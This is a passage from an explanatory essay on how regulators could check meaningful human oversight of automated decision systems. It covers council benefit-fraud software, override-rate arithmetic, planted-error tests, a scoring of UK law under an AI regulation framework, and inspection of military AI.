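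Responsibility also has to shift when someone changes the system. If the council retrained the model on its own past claims, the contractor's tests would no longer describe the software in use. The council should then take on the developer's duties for what it changed. Under the EU Act's rules, a deployer can become a provider. The company that built the underlying general-purpose model would still have to tell the contractor about the model's limits, since neither the contractor nor the council can examine how the company trained it.

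### Seven checks and how to game them

Langer and colleagues expect compliance testing to fall somewhere between checklists and experiments. Checklists are cheap, but an organisation can complete one even if its oversight does not work. Experiments with the actual reviewers show whether they catch errors, but require money and people who know how to run them. An inspector could use seven kinds of evidence, some closer to a checklist and others closer to an experiment.

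| Check | What it reveals | How an organisation could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing and time per case | Whether a proper review was possible | Report averages that hide rushed cases, or leave files open on screen |
| Authority to refuse | Whether staff can say no without being punished | Publish a right to refuse but keep targets that discourage it |
| Logs | What the reviewer opened, saw and did | Have staff click through every page and paste in standard reasons |
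| Override rates | How often people disagree with the system | Set a quota of harmless overrides |
| Planted errors | What share of known errors reviewers catch | Warn staff, or plant only obvious errors |
| Stop drills | Whether the system stops, how quickly, and whether work can continue | Announce the drill and put the best staff on duty |
| Independent audit | Whether the evidence supports the organisation's claims | Choose a friendly auditor and limit what they can see |

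Staffing is the best place to start because an inspector can check it with simple arithmetic, without running an experiment. If 140 claims a day need 15 minutes each, the work takes 35 hours, or five officers working seven-hour days. A council that employs one officer has failed. But adequate staffing only makes a proper review possible and doesn't guarantee it, since five officers could still approve everything.

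Authority is harder to judge from documents. The inspector would need to read the officers' targets and appraisals, and ask officers in private what happened to the last person who refused a recommendation. The inspector can also check the logs to see whether refusals took effect or a manager reversed them. Detailed logs put staff under close surveillance, so the law should limit the use of logs to checking the system of review.

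Planting errors for the officer to find comes closest to testing control directly. Airports already do something similar by adding images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of real luggage. The council could put invented claims with known answers into the officer's queue and remove them before they affected anyone's payments. The invented claims would need to include correct decisions as well as wrong ones, because an officer who overturned everything would catch every planted error.

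Small tests give only a rough estimate. If an officer caught 5 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 9% to 49%. Combining the results of several officers would narrow the range for the office as a whole, though the combined figure would be less informative about each officer. The test also requires somebody to know the right answer, which is difficult where fairness is in dispute. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions and no system can satisfy all of them at once.

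They also say it is unclear how often organisations should repeat these tests, since a software update or a change of staff can make the results outdated. Small councils could share the cost by having a regulator or the supplier run the main test, then running a shorter one with their own officers.

A stop drill should measure the time from the first sign of trouble until the system is in a safe state, including the time spent finding someone with the authority to stop it. Staff should then work without the system for a day to show that they can.

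An independent auditor can test the other six kinds of evidence only with the right to choose which cases to examine and to speak to staff without a manager present. If the council selects the files, the audit's findings will mostly reflect that selection. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and using empirical tests where its results aren't clear enough. That seems right for low-risk systems. But a clear checklist result is not very reassuring for software that can stop a family's income, so planted-error tests should be compulsory for such software.

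### Why an override rate tells you so little

An override rate doesn't measure whether the overrides were correct, but regulators may be tempted to rely on it because it is easy to collect and publish. Suppose the fraud software decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. The officer overrides it 30 times, correcting 12 errors and turning 18 correct decisions into wrong ones. Her override rate is 3%, and her overrides raise the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 56.

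She has caught 12 of the 50 errors, or 24%. The number of wrong outcomes is now

50 − 12 + 18 = 56

She disagreed with the software and was sometimes right, but her work added six mistakes overall. Her employer could still honestly report that she had corrected 12 errors.

Her override rate is 30 in 1,000, or 3%. The rate would be the same if all 30 overrides had corrected errors, leaving 20 wrong outcomes, or if all 30 had been mistakes, leaving 80. Her overrides reduce the total number of errors only if more than half of them are right. Only 40% were, and the council can't learn this by counting overrides.

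To find out, the council would have to recheck all 30 overrides and a random sample of the 970 decisions she did not override. Of those 970, 38 (about 4%) are wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain roughly four errors, though it could easily contain two or six. Someone other than the officer would have to recheck the decisions, preferably without knowing what she or the software had decided.

A minimum override rate would make things worse. If the council told her to override at least 5% of decisions, she could meet the target by overturning 20 more at random. Since about 96% of the decisions she left alone were right, nearly all of those changes would be errors.

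The council also needs to know what kinds of mistakes she makes, since it may be more concerned about wrongly stopping a family's money than about a small overpayment.

### Scoring British law on human control

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to compare what governments' written rules provide. It groups 25 criteria into five categories, from safety to economic impact, and divides the criteria into smaller questions. An evaluator fixes a date, lists the official documents that count, and scores each question from 1 (no provision) to 5 (a comprehensive provision), citing the text that justifies the score. If the evaluator can't tell whether a provision exists, they leave the question unscored.

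Prabhakar and colleagues compare the policies of seven countries and the EU but leave full scoring to future work. The table applies their human-control questions, and some related ones, to UK rules at the start of December 2026. It includes Acts that Parliament has passed even if they are not fully in force, as the framework allows.

| Question | UK score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do rules require a human in the loop for critical decisions? | 3 | Data protection law does so for some decisions that use sensitive data |
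| Do they define meaningful human control? | 2 | The law uses "meaningful" without defining it |
| Do they deal with oversight of autonomous systems? | 3 | There are rules for cars and weapons, but none specifically for AI agents |
| Do they provide for override and shutdown? | 3 | The Automated Vehicles Act does, but there is no general power |
| Do they restrict systems that nobody can contain? | 1 | No such restriction exists |
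| Do they provide for monitoring of compliance? | 3 | The ICO can investigate, but the Ministry of Defence checks itself |
| Do they set penalties? | 3 | Penalties exist for data protection and vehicles, but not for frontier AI |
| Are they legally binding? | 1 to 4 | It depends on which documents count |

The first four questions make up the framework's criterion on human oversight, and their scores average 2.75. The score for defining control might rise to 3 once the ICO's guidance is final. Prabhakar and colleagues want evaluators to score independently before comparing results, and a second evaluator could reasonably score several of these questions a point higher or lower.

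The last row shows how much the score depends on which documents are included. The government's 2023 White Paper would score 1 for legal force, because the framework puts white papers at the bottom of the scale. Data protection law would score at least 4, because it binds nearly every organisation that handles personal data. Evaluators could praise or criticise Britain by selecting documents that suit their view, so the framework requires them to list the documents before scoring.

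Human oversight also contributes only 4% of the overall score under the standard weights. If Parliament adopted a perfect definition of meaningful control, Britain's total would rise by 0.03 points on the five-point scale. The separate scores are more useful for readers who care about control.

Prabhakar and colleagues say clearly that their framework scores policy documents, not results, so a high score wouldn't necessarily mean good control. The framework gives full marks for requiring a human in the loop for every critical decision in high-risk uses, whether or not the human improves those decisions. A country could get a 5 by requiring an officer to review every benefits claim, even if the officer had only three minutes for each one.

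### Checking classified military systems

The armed forces can carry out several of these checks inside a secure building, so secrecy does not rule them out. They can calculate how many seconds an operator has for each target and log what appeared on the screen. They can also run stop drills during exercises and plant errors in simulations, for example by showing an operator a school that the software has labelled as a barracks. Simulations are also useful because the examiners know the right answer.

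The results would be useful in a weapon's legal review, as long as the forces repeated the tests after retraining its software. But operators being tested in a simulator may be more careful than they would be on the tenth night of a campaign. Authority to refuse is also harder to test in an organisation that depends on obedience, so an inspector would need to check what happened to operators who had refused on real operations.

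A publication requirement mostly wouldn't work for military systems, because an enemy who knew that British operators had eight seconds per target, or rarely questioned a certain kind of match, could exploit it. Appeals can't expose mistakes as they do when a claimant challenges a decision, because someone killed in an air strike can't appeal and their family may never learn which country fired. Without reliable records of civilian deaths, the Ministry of Defence couldn't work out how many of its operators' decisions were wrong, even internally.

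Independent inspection of military AI could work even though an ordinary commercial audit wouldn't. Britain has a model in the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge whose staff inspect the secret work of the intelligence agencies. The Commissioner publishes an annual report with the sensitive parts removed. A similar inspector for military AI could examine logs, choose the test cases and question operators in private. The public wouldn't see most of the evidence, but it would be relying on an independent inspector instead of the department that is buying the weapons, as it does now.
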